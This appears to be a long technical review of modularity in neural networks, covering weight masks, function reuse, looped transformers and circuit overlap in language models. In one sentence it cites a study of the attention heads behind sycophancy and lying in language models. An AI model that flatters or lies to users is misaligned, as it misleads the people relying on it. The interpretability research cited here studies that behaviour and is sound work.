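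When a function fails under another function's mask, this shows only that the mask deleted weights the function needs. Suppose two functions share 500 weights and each also needs 10 of its own. A mask that keeps only the first function's weights deletes the second function's 10, so the masked network performs the first function and fails at the second. A mask for the second function does the reverse. This looks like complete specialisation, although the IoU of the two sets is 500/520, or 0.96. Inverting the masks is a stricter test of specialisation, because either inverted mask removes the 500 shared weights and makes both functions fail.

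### Adding and multiplying in one network

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. The networks had 42 inputs, ten for each of the four digits and two for the operation, and 20 outputs for the two digits of the answer. Both operations use the same inputs and outputs, which favours sharing weights, so separate weights in the middle would suggest that networks tend to specialise. One network was feedforward, with five layers of 2,000 neurons, and the other was an LSTM with a state of 256 numbers, which received the whole problem at each of three steps. After training, both solved nearly every problem.

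In both networks, the masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers than in between. The multiplication mask kept 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, so the IoU could not exceed about 0.26 even if multiplication used every weight that addition used. Accuracy is more informative. The averages over ten runs were:

| Network | Problem | Addition mask | Addition mask inverted | Multiplication mask | Multiplication mask inverted |
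|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 100% | 13% | 1% | 20% |
| | Multiplication | 0% | 69% | 100% | 17% |
| LSTM | Addition | 100% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| | Multiplication | 3% | 6% | 100% | 2% |

With either mask, a network performs that mask's operation perfectly and almost always fails at the other. Given a multiplication problem under the addition mask, the feedforward network tends to add the numbers, while the LSTM tends to output neither the sum nor the product. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM's two operations are more intertwined.

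The feedforward network's errors may arise because the addition mask is trained only on problems marked for addition, so it can drop the weights that distinguish the two instructions. Without those weights, the network might add in every case, even if most of its other weights served both operations. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence that the network has a separate adder and multiplier.

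Inverting the masks showed a partial separation in the feedforward network, but only in one direction. Removing addition's weights reduced addition to 13% but left multiplication at 69%, while removing multiplication's weights reduced both operations to 20% or less, so there was no double dissociation. In the LSTM, removing either set of weights ruined both operations. Shared weights in the input and output layers could cause these failures even if the hidden layers were cleanly divided. Inverting the masks in the hidden layers alone would help test this, but Csordás and colleagues did so only on their network with two additions. They conclude that networks have some tendency to use different weights for different functions, but that the separation may be too weak to stop the functions from interfering with each other during learning.

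How a network receives its tasks and gives its answers seems to affect where the separation appears. Shi and colleagues trained a network to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of numbers, with a separate group of outputs for each rule. For each rule, they selected the quarter of the weights in each matrix that most affected that rule's outputs. The selected weights in early layers tended to matter for several rules, and those in deeper layers for one or a few. Unlike in the network that adds or multiplies, sharing did not rise again towards the outputs, probably because each rule had its own outputs. Specialisation was much weaker without a training penalty that encouraged small or absent weights.

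At the other extreme, subnetworks for closely related tasks can share nearly all their weights. In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) learned masks for networks that steer towards a chosen target. The targets were objects of four colours in a simple grid world and sea creatures in an underwater simulator. Of the weights that at least one task used, all the tasks shared 97% in the grid world and 98% in the simulator. About 1.5% were specific to a task, and more than 80% of these were attached to the inputs that specify the target. The grid-world subnetworks still generally did best on their own colours, so masks can perform well on their own tasks even when they overlap almost completely, as in the example of 500 shared weights.

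These networks are not strong evidence against specialisation, because their tasks differ in little except the target. The grid-world masks also removed only 13% of the network's weights, so they may have kept many that no task needed, which would exaggerate how many weights the tasks share.

### Weights that serve a single class

Clusters of neurons mostly did not match the classes of an image classifier, but individual weights might still do so. Csordás and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They trained a control mask on all ten, then ten more masks that each left out a different class. Weights used only for the missing class should disappear from the mask trained without it. They did not train masks on single classes because a mask trained only on cats could succeed by making the network label every image "cat". They always used the control mask in the output layer,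 because otherwise a mask could simply disconnect the output for the missing class.

In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network with 93% accuracy, the drop was close to 100%. Training the small network without dropout made the drops roughly 30 to 40% smaller, so dropout seems to make a network depend more on weights that serve one class.

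The new mistakes suggest which features the classes share. Without its aeroplane-specific weights, the network often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. It confused trucks with cars, which have similar shapes and often appear on roads. It also confused cats with dogs, and removing the weights for one of these animals improved accuracy on the other. The confusions were similar in all the networks, which suggests they depend more on the images than on the architecture. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that such shared features may be spurious, since a blue background is not part of an aeroplane.

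The size of the drops in accuracy is harder to interpret. While a mask trains on nine classes, the output for the missing class stays connected but is never the right answer. Any weight that raises this output adds to the error, so training may delete it even if other classes make some use of it. A few deletions late in the network might be enough to stop it from predicting the class, while leaving most of the weights that help to recognise the class in place. The experiment therefore shows that a network can lose one class with little effect on the others, but not how many weights only that class uses.

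In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied SalUn, a method that makes a classifier forget a class by retraining only the weights to which the error on that class is most sensitive. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, SalUn selected largely the same weights for different classes. The forgotten class was just as easy to recover from the network's activations after retraining a random set of weights of the same size as after retraining the set SalUn selected.

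This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a class may depend mostly on shared weights and still have a few of its own. SalUn selects weights that matter for a class, whether or not other classes need them, while the masks of Csordás and colleagues remove the weights that the other nine classes don't need.

### A rule with two halves

In the experiments so far, each function had its own instruction, output or set of examples during training. Lepori and colleagues ask whether a network also separates the parts of a task when it only learns them together. A network has what they call structural compositionality to the extent that it breaks a task into simpler parts, called subroutines, and carries out each one in a separate subnetwork. Alternatively, the network could match new inputs to a stored template for the whole rule, without checking each part separately.

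Their networks learn to pick the odd one out of four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth lacks one or both of these properties. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, compares the lists in pairs, and chooses the image least similar to the others. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

To look for a subnetwork for "inside", Lepori and colleagues train a mask on a version of the problem in which contact is irrelevant. Three images then have one shape inside the other, touching or not, and the odd image does not. They evaluate the finished subnetwork on two test sets that follow the original rule, so that three images always satisfy both halves:

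- In the target test, the shapes in the odd image touch, but neither is inside the other. Only the "inside" half of the rule can identify it.
- In the other test, one shape in the odd image is inside the other, but they don't touch. Only the "contact" half can identify it.

The two differences in accuracy introduced earlier are then the target test minus the other test, with any accuracy below 25% counted as 25% so that differences below the level of guessing don't create a false pattern. For a perfectly separate "inside" subnetwork, the results would be:

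| | Target test | Other test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork alone | 100% | 25% | +75 |
| Network without it | 25% | 100% | −75 |

A network that learned only a template for the whole rule should give a difference of about zero in both rows. Values in between indicate partial separation. In the feedforward network of Csordás and colleagues, the same subtraction gives +100 and −56 for addition and +99 and −3 for multiplication, so only the second number distinguishes the two operations.

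Lepori and colleagues used two image networks, ResNet-50 and the wider Wide ResNet-50. Besides "inside and contact", these networks learned "inside and number" and "number and contact", where "number" means that an image contains the required number of shapes. For each rule, they trained three copies of each network from different random starting weights, then learned three masks per copy for each half of the rule. They also tried a vision transformer, but it never reached the 90% accuracy they required.

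The language experiments used BERT-Small, with four sentences instead of four images. In one task, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, as in "the pilot near the trees is tired", and in the fourth either the subject or the verb was plural. The two halves of the rule were the grammatical number of the subject and that of the verb. Another task paired a pronoun such as "herself" with the noun it refers to, and both tasks also had plural versions. The relevant noun was always the second word, so a network could find it by position without analysing the grammar. Lepori and colleagues accept this because they want to know how a network arranges the two halves, not how it computes each one.

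### Which halves separated

The subnetworks alone gave a significant positive difference for every combination of network, rule and half. But masks on random networks can produce positive differences too, so the results of removing the subnetworks matter more. For the image networks, this table shows whether the difference after removal was significant at the 5% level:

| Rule | Subnetwork removed | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
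|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | Inside | No | No |
| | Contact | No | Yes |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
| | Number | Yes | No |
| Number and contact | Contact | Yes | Yes |
| | Number | No | No |

In BERT-Small, the difference was significant for subjects, pronouns and the nouns they refer to, but not for verbs. In total, eight of the 16 removals gave a significant difference. Lepori and colleagues say the Wide ResNet-50 results largely reproduce those for ResNet-50, but only "contact" in the rule "number and contact" was significant in both.

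The samples were small, so a missing effect is only weak evidence against specialisation. For "inside and contact", only two of the three ResNet-50 copies learned the rule. However, the significant results come from mask settings chosen to separate the halves.

"Number and contact" was the clearest mixed case. Removing the "contact" subnetwork from ResNet-50 harmed performance on the contact test much more than on the number test, but removing the "number" subnetwork produced no clear difference between the tests. Lepori and colleagues infer that the network handles contact in a small, modular subnetwork and number more diffusely. The results were much the same when they first pruned the networks to the weights needed for the whole rule, so the pattern does not depend on having many spare weights.

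Their counts of the kept weights support the claim that the "contact" subnetwork is separable, but not that it is small. In two of the three networks, the "contact" masks kept about 8 million and 6 million weights, all in the last of the four stages of convolutional layers. The "number" masks in those networks kept fewer than 0.7 million weights but covered the whole network. Removing even a few early weights can disturb everything computed after them, which might explain why the "number" subnetwork was harder to remove cleanly despite being smaller. The search for mask settings also included "number" masks limited to later stages, but these either separated the halves less well or missed the required accuracy.

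Lepori and colleagues measured overlap in one ResNet-50 trained on "inside and number", where both removals had shown the predicted pattern. The intersection over union (IoU) between the two halves was 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24 to 0.32 in the two final layers. These values are low partly because the calculation used only weights shared by all three masks for a half, and the three masks for "number" had few weights in common.

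### Pretraining

BERT-Small separated the halves more reliably when it started from weights already trained on language. The masks for subjects and verbs also tended to be smaller, keeping 9,000 to 840,000 weights in the pretrained models, compared with 50,000 to 3.4 million in models trained from scratch. There is less evidence for the singular pronoun task, since only one of the three pretrained models learned it.

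Pretraining had no obvious effect on the image networks. Lepori and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. The pictures came from the datasets for the three rules, whereas the BERT weights came from general language training. The contrast with BERT may therefore reflect how much new material the pretraining provided rather than a difference between language and vision.

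### What would count against specialisation

The strongest evidence against specialisation would be finding that removing a subnetwork harms both functions equally, even when each function's mask works well and shared input and output weights are left in place. The experiments so far have not fully met these conditions. The addition and multiplication masks removed shared input and output weights, and the failures in the image networks were found in few copies.

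Poor performance on new combinations would not be enough to show that a system lacks separate parts. Lepori and colleagues give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but assigns blue a very low probability. It might label a blue circle red.

Masks over weights can miss some separation between functions. Saha and colleagues removed combinations of neurons' activity in recurrent networks that earlier work had judged not to be modular, and they report double dissociations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons for one domain harms that domain more than removing another domain's neurons does.

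A more basic limit, which Lepori and colleagues acknowledge, is that researchers must specify the subroutines before training the masks, and a network might be specialised for functions they didn't think to test. The network that adds and multiplies modulo 100, for example, could use one set of weights for the last digit of the answer and another for the first, whichever operation it is performing. Masks for addition and multiplication would then overlap heavily, suggesting no specialisation, while masks for the two digits would pick out separate weights. A negative result therefore applies only to the functions tested.

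A subnetwork's function is easier to name when researchers have designed the tasks. Shi and colleagues note that they specified the rules and outputs themselves, so it is still unclear whether comparable subnetworks can be found when tasks are implicit or a component's role depends on context.

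## Reuse: whether the same function uses the same weights

A network can keep different functions in separate weights and still learn the same function several times. Reuse means learning the function once and applying the same weights in every task that requires it.

Reuse is different from composition, in which one part of a network works on the output of another. A network that computes (a + b) + c using two adders with separate weights composes them without reusing either, since the second adder takes the first one's output. Applying one adder to two unrelated pairs of numbers is reuse without composition.

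### Learning addition twice

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. Each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs, so the two sums started out on different connections, unlike addition and multiplication in the earlier experiment. Any sharing in the hidden layers therefore had to come from training.

To avoid interference, the feedforward network received one pair at a time, with the inputs for the other set to zero. One LSTM received both pairs together for six steps and could process them in any order, while another received the first pair for three steps and then the second for three. The average accuracies, where guessing would give 1%, were:

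| Network | Sum | Mask for a + b | Same mask inverted | Mask for c + d | Same mask inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | a + b | 100% | 20% | 1% | 92% |
| | c + d | 1% | 94% | 100% | 21% |
| LSTM, pairs together | a + b | 100% | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| | c + d | 1% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| LSTM, pairs in turn | a + b | 100% | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| | c + d | 1% | 96% | 100% | 3% |

Removing the weights for the first sum leaves accuracy on the second at 94% in the feedforward network and at 96% or 100% in the LSTMs, so these networks learned addition twice. They separated two identical operations more cleanly than the earlier networks separated addition from multiplication. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

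Removing the input and output weights for a + b could by itself explain the loss of that sum. To check this, they inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and kept all the input and output weights that the full task needed. With the hidden weights for a + b removed, the feedforward network scored 7% on a + b and 62% on c + d, and the LSTM that received the pairs together scored 16% and 97%. The separation therefore extends to the hidden layers, though it is less clean in the feedforward network.

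As mentioned earlier, accuracy on both sums stayed at about 90% when the input and output layers were left whole, which complicates this picture. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each solve the problem. If so, the penalty on mask size makes each mask keep one subnetwork and drop the others. After the hidden weights for a + b are removed, the network might compute that sum with spare copies, but it might also use the hidden weights for c + d, which would be a form of reuse that the masks missed. Removing the hidden weights for both sums at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

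The task also does little to favour sharing one adder, because each sum has plenty of examples and two adders achieve the same low error as one. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training has no strong tendency towards reuse, but it does not show that networks are unable to learn it.

Dietz and Klakow (2024), in *Block-Operations*, changed the task so that reuse would improve accuracy on new examples. Their networks added two pairs of single digits, each modulo 10. The first pair could be any two digits, but in training the second pair always combined one digit from 0 to 4 with one from 5 to 9. A network that used the same adder for both pairs could handle the missing combinations because it would have learned them from the first pair. Feedforward networks of every size scored 0% on them, below the 10% expected from guessing. A network can do worse than guessing if it learns which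 answers never occur in training. When one digit of the second pair is 2, for example, the training sums end in 7, 8, 9, 0 or 1, so the network can learn never to answer 2 to 6, which are the right answers when the other digit is also from 0 to 4.

### The same digits with rearranged pixels

Csordás and colleagues also trained one network on 11 versions of MNIST in turn. Each version rearranged the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. A network can adapt to a new version without relearning the digits. Rearranging the first layer's weights to match the pixels gives the hidden neurons exactly the same signals as before, so all the later weights can stay as they are.

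In this experiment, the experimenters trained the weights and masks together. After each task, they froze the weights that its mask kept, gave the others new random values and started a new mask. They reset the first layer for every task and never froze it, so earlier tasks could not interfere with learning a new arrangement.

Ideally, every task would share all its later weights with the tasks before it. While the network had enough free weights, the tasks shared less than 20%. Sharing became common only when the free weights ran out, which happened first in the small output layer.

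In another version, each new mask started with a keep-probability of 0.88 for weights that the previous task used and 0.27 for new ones. The later layers then shared far more weights. This bias requires knowing in advance which old weights suit the new task, and Csordás and colleagues point out that this is usually unknown.

The unbiased version puts the old weights at a disadvantage because the first layer is random at the start of each task. The frozen weights therefore receive signals unlike those they were trained on, while the free weights can adapt. Low sharing under these conditions shows which solution gradient descent reaches most easily, but not that the old weights were unsuitable.

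### New combinations under the same rules

SCAN is a dataset of commands that a network must translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Some of its splits keep certain combinations out of the training set. In one, the test examples are longer than the training examples. In another, "jump" appears in training only on its own, and the test set contains commands such as "jump twice".

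Networks usually do badly on these splits, for one of two reasons. A network might have learned a general rule for "twice" but seen too little of "jump" to treat it like other verbs. Or it might have learned no general rule, only patterns that indicate when to produce each action.

To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of command, so that a lack of training on some kinds could not fully explain a failure. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on the training set of each split, and tested the masked network on the test set, where accuracy was much lower than on the training set.

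They found a similar pattern in the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written as text. They trained a separate transformer on each of five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, linear equations, differentiation, sorting, and collecting terms. Each network learned easy, medium and hard problems, and they then trained the mask on the easy ones alone. Accuracy on the hard problems fell for all five kinds. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets include some easy problems, which a network can solve even if it fails on everything else.

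The inference from these results to the absence of a general rule has five steps:

1. The whole network can solve the test examples.
2. The examples used to train the mask involve every rule that the test examples require.
3. The mask keeps the weights that carry out those rules in the whole network.
4. If each rule had a single set of weights, the masked network would therefore still solve the test examples.
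5. It often fails on them, so the network must be using weights specific to certain combinations instead of general rules.

The second premise is doubtful for some splits. A network that applies a general rule might use certain weights only to track its position in a long output, and a mask trained on short commands would remove them. In the "jump" split, the mask removed almost half of the weights leading to the LSTM's output for JUMP. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned patterns for when to output JUMP. But the mask only had to keep enough weights for the LSTM to output JUMP when the command was "jump" alone. The rule for "twice" could be intact, with too few weights left for the LSTM to output JUMP in other contexts.

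The penalty on mask size also causes a more serious problem for the third premise. Suppose a network has a general rule that uses 1,000 weights and a shortcut for short commands that uses 300. Both work on the mask's training examples, so the penalty favours the shortcut, and the masked network fails on long commands. This failure would show that short commands don't need the general rule, not that the network lacks it.

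Csordás and colleagues also report that the masked networks did significantly better on the SCAN test sets than networks trained only on the corresponding training sets, so some of the weights the masks kept do carry over to new combinations. The results support the narrower conclusion that some combinations depend on weights that other combinations under the same rules don't need.

A more direct test would be to search for a subnetwork that performs a general "repeat" operation, whatever action is repeated. Lepori and colleagues object that the SCAN experiments never did this. Their own masks did target parts of a rule, but each of their networks learned only one rule, so they didn't test reuse in different contexts either.

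### Why sharing may be hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because ordinary networks have difficulty with routing, which means moving data to the part that should process it. To use one adder for both pairs, a network must bring c and d to where a and b arrive, in the same format, and then send the result to a different output. Only the weights can do this, and weights normally transform data as they move it. If ten neurons represent a digit, copying their activations unchanged to ten other neurons takes 100 weights, of which ten must be 1 and the rest 0. Training has no tendency to produce such a pattern, and learning a second adder may be easier.

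A later experiment supports the part of this explanation about format. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) trained networks to apply chains of functions to one of eight symbols, as in d(a(b(3))). They divided the functions into two groups and, in one version, never mixed the groups within a training chain. On chains that alternated between the groups, a transformer with shared layers averaged 75% accuracy, with large differences between runs. An improved transformer, the neural data router, also averaged 75%, while a bidirectional LSTM scored 100%.

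In a failed run of the neural data router, the network represented the symbol 6 differently after functions from the first group than after functions from the second. It had not learned to apply either group's functions to the other group's version of the symbol. Successful runs had a single representation for each symbol. In a different version of the task, the neural data router reached 100% only when half of the functions and six of the eight symbols appeared in both groups' training chains.

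If routing is the obstacle, making it easier should encourage reuse. Dietz and Klakow divided each layer's activations into blocks and added a component that can copy a block unchanged to another place. On the modified double addition, where feedforward networks scored 0%, their network sometimes learned to reuse its adder perfectly. They also cut MNIST images into four pieces and rearranged them, much like the rearranged pixels above. Their network learned more slowly than a feedforward network or a transformer but eventually did better. Its internal signals showed that it first put the pieces back in order and then classified the digit. These results fit the routing explanation, but the design also makes it easier to learn operations such as addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

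Attention also moves data, but Csordás and colleagues doubt that its current form solves the problem. A transformer applies the same weights at every position within a layer, so it could compute a × b + c × d with one multiplier working at two positions. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

Some networks avoid this by running the same block of layers repeatedly. Even in these networks, attention only selects which vectors enter the block. It can't redirect signals inside the block or rearrange the entries of a vector. Csordás and colleagues accept that attention might help if all the functions in a block had the same inputs and outputs and each step performed only one function, but training doesn't guarantee these conditions.

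### Facts needed at two depths

The problem with a × b × c also arises when a language model has to combine facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts and on questions that join two of them. For example, the model might have to work out when Barack's wife was born from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964.

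After very long training, the model answered new two-step questions almost perfectly if their facts had appeared in other two-step questions. If the facts had appeared only on their own, its accuracy stayed at zero even after two million training steps. Wang and colleagues replaced activations, observed the effect, and found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact and the upper layers the second. The model therefore needs a second copy of any fact used in the second step, and training did not favor storing one for facts that appeared only on their own.

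A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, needs only one copy. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one with two loops on a similar task. It correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions drawn from the same collection of facts as its two-step training questions, but only 8.3% of those drawn from a second collection, whose facts it had seen only individually. The model could recall each individual fact in one loop, and after one loop it assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct intermediate answer, so neither missing facts nor the first step explains the failures.

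The problem was the format of the intermediate answer. The second loop received it as an activation vector that pointed in quite a different direction from the word embeddings the same layers normally take as input. When Fu and colleagues replaced about half of the vector with that answer's embedding, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for both kinds of question, without further training. This is the strongest evidence that the format was the problem, because only the input to the shared weights changed.

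Loops that share weights don't always perform the same function. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped transformers to follow eight links in a graph. One model advanced mainly one link per loop on some examples and two on others. They then froze such a model and trained a small linear layer to adjust the vectors entering one extra loop. Depending on the adjustment, the same weights advanced one link with 99.6% accuracy or two links with 98.2% accuracy. The attention patterns account for part of this difference. Across three models, copying these patterns from an adjusted run to an unadjusted one raised accuracy at advancing one link from 39.2% to 61.6%.

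*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that a layer's average effect within its own loop is nearly the same each time it runs, but that its effect on the final output depends on when it runs.

Forcing a network to reuse weights can also make a task easier to learn. *Inside the Loop* (2026) compares a block of four layers run eight times with a transformer of 32 separate layers, on a task with eight successive steps. The looped model solved the task in every training run. The 32-layer model never did under the same training, but it succeeded with a lower learning rate or with training signals for its intermediate layers.

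### Reuse in pretrained language models

Large language models sometimes reuse a function even when their design doesn't force them to. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

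Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in one feedforward block, about 0.2% of the block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%. The same selection method selected 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all of them among the 28 for addition. Because these sets are smaller, their intersection over union with the addition set is only 0.57 for months and 0.54 for weekdays.

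Feucht and colleagues also took the part of the model's activations that represents the result in a question about months and inserted it into an unrelated addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. This is better evidence of reuse than overlap alone, since the later layers could use a result from one task in another.

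The tasks may share fewer incoming weights than the number of shared neurons suggests. Each of these neurons has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the two results. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons received one number through each set, but in plain addition all of them received both numbers through both sets.

This result is compatible with the routing explanation. In all four tasks, attention brings both numbers to the same position before the same layer, so the data never has to return to weights it has already passed. Each prompt required only one addition, so the result does not show what the model does when one sum depends on another. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the second half of the layers in pretrained models does not build on intermediate results from earlier layers. This suggests that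 such models may do little of the step-by-step composition for which reuse at different depths would matter.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, started from a function and searched for its uses, the approach recommended in the objection about SCAN. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length and found three attention heads in one layer that track how many words remain. They then searched 10,000 text samples and 5,000 conversations for places where that layer's attention output resembled its output near the end of those sentences. The matches included the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

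The evidence for these further uses is mostly correlational, but in prompts with several strings of equal length, changing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings changed where the model expected the next one to end. For the tweets and tables, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the signal is present, but not that the model's predictions would fail without the three heads.

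## Sharing and recombining subnetworks across related tasks

One network learned addition twice, with separate weights for each sum, so tasks that require the same function don't always share parts. Four kinds of evidence suggest that other networks do share parts between tasks: the parts behind two tasks may overlap, the parts found for one task may work on another, a combination of parts may do something that none of them does alone, and a failure to use shared parts may predict a model's mistakes. Much of this evidence concerns circuits, which researchers usually find by changing activations rather than masking weights.

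### Overlap between circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In the names task, the model reads text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" and should answer "Anna". In the colours task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and should give the colour of one of them.

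In both tasks, some heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later heads, called movers, copy a word from the text into the answer. The steps in between differ. In the names task, three inhibition heads stop the movers from attending to the repeated name, and a "negative mover" makes that name less likely. In the colours task, three other heads collect information on what the question is about and direct the movers to the right colour.

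The two circuits have 29 and 28 heads and share 25, which is 78% of the 32 heads in either circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two, so chance can't explain the overlap. But the shared heads might be ones that most tasks need, so Merullo and colleagues examined two further tasks, completing a range of years and naming a country's capital. The years circuit shared 17% of its components with the names circuit and 22% with the colours circuit, and the capitals circuit shared 25% with each.

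These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they include feedforward blocks, which make up at least half of the years and capitals circuits but were excluded from the comparison of names and colours. Among attention heads alone, the names circuit contains 3 of the 9 heads for years, 4 of the 7 for capitals, and 25 of the 28 for colours. Names and colours still have the most in common, but much of what they share is not specific to those two tasks.

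The name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large but none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of the ten heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL acted as movers in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach the same answer, so two tasks are less likely to rely on exactly the same heads.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared ten circuits within one transformer of 58 million weights, which they had trained to edit strings of symbols. Six of the operations take a single string:

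| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

Mondorf and colleagues studied circuits for a set of string operations, four of which join two strings or delete one of them. To find the circuit for each operation, they used continuous sparsification to learn a mask over the activations of individual neurons, and replaced the removed activations with their averages. Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.20 and 0.30, but pairs among reverse, swap and shift had an IoU between 0.36 and 0.42.

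Two random circuits that each keep 20% of the neurons would have an IoU of about 0.11. If each kept 39%, as the largest circuit does, the IoU would be about 0.24. These baselines may be too low, because circuits tend to concentrate in certain layers. The copy circuit, for example, keeps almost nothing in the feedforward blocks of the decoder, the half of the model that generates the output. Random sets that match each circuit's number of neurons in every layer would be a fairer comparison.

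Several studies from 2026 use better baselines. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads involved in sycophancy and lying, and tests their overlap against random sets matched by layer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) varies the size of the circuits for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The overlap peaked for a compact core and then fell as the circuits grew, whereas it should have kept rising if the shared neurons were part of a large general-purpose pool. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) adds an upper limit for the overlap by finding the circuit for the same task twice, from different halves of the data. In Gemma-3-12B, circuits for different judging tasks shared about half or more of their components, and two circuits for the same task overlapped at least as much.

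These baselines can't show whether a shared part does the same job in both tasks. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of whole heads and feedforward blocks overlap even for tasks as unrelated as addition and ARC, a question-answering test, while circuits made of single neurons are task-specific. They conclude that tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm, which weakens the inference from the 25 shared heads. A head's output can also differ between tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose output relates to cities when the model has to name capitals, and to companies when it has to name the makers of products. One could still call this a single function, such as retrieving the kind of answer the question needs.

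### Using one task's circuit on another task

Merullo and colleagues went beyond overlap by trying to make the colours circuit work like the names circuit. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads from the names task were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of picking out the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours:

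| Heads redirected | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The experimenters had to know the right answer to do this, so the model did not solve the task unaided. The negative mover's help is also unsurprising, since it makes whatever it attends to less likely. The effect on the movers is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the names circuit. The link between inhibition heads and movers therefore works in both tasks, even though the model does not use it well in the colour task. But both tasks end by copying one of several words from the text, so the result may apply only to tasks of this kind.

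Mondorf and colleagues ran each operation's circuit unchanged on the other operations. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy and the echo circuit with 83%, but the copy circuit could not perform the other operations. One would expect this if copying were a component of repeating and echoing.

Similar outputs can make transfer look better than it is. The correct outputs for copy and swap, for example, differ only in the first and last symbols. Mondorf and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a circuit's predictions match the full model's. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over the whole output but 0.01 at the positions where the correct answers differ, so it was still copying. A circuit's size can also explain some of the transfer. The circuit that did well on all four operations that take two strings was the largest of the ten, with 39% of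 the neurons.

Transfer was not closely related to overlap either. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most but did worse on one another's tasks than several other circuits did. The patterns of transfer between single-string operations also did not appear when Mondorf and colleagues replaced the removed activations with zeros instead of averages.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies the attention heads behind contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to reuse material from its prompt. Searching for these heads using different kinds of relation between words produced different sets, but the sets repeatedly shared a core of heads that also affected other kinds of relation.

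Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested how far transfer depends on the form of the answer. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of two symbols and selected eight attention heads that made its preference for "yes" or "no" depend on how often each symbol occurred. They set the outputs of these heads to zero while the model read 16 short reports in English and judged which of two states more of the reports supported. Without this change, the model's accuracy was 77.2%.

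| Heads removed | Drop in accuracy on the reports |
|---|---|
| Eight selected on the reports | 15.2 points |
| Eight selected on symbols | 8.2 points |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

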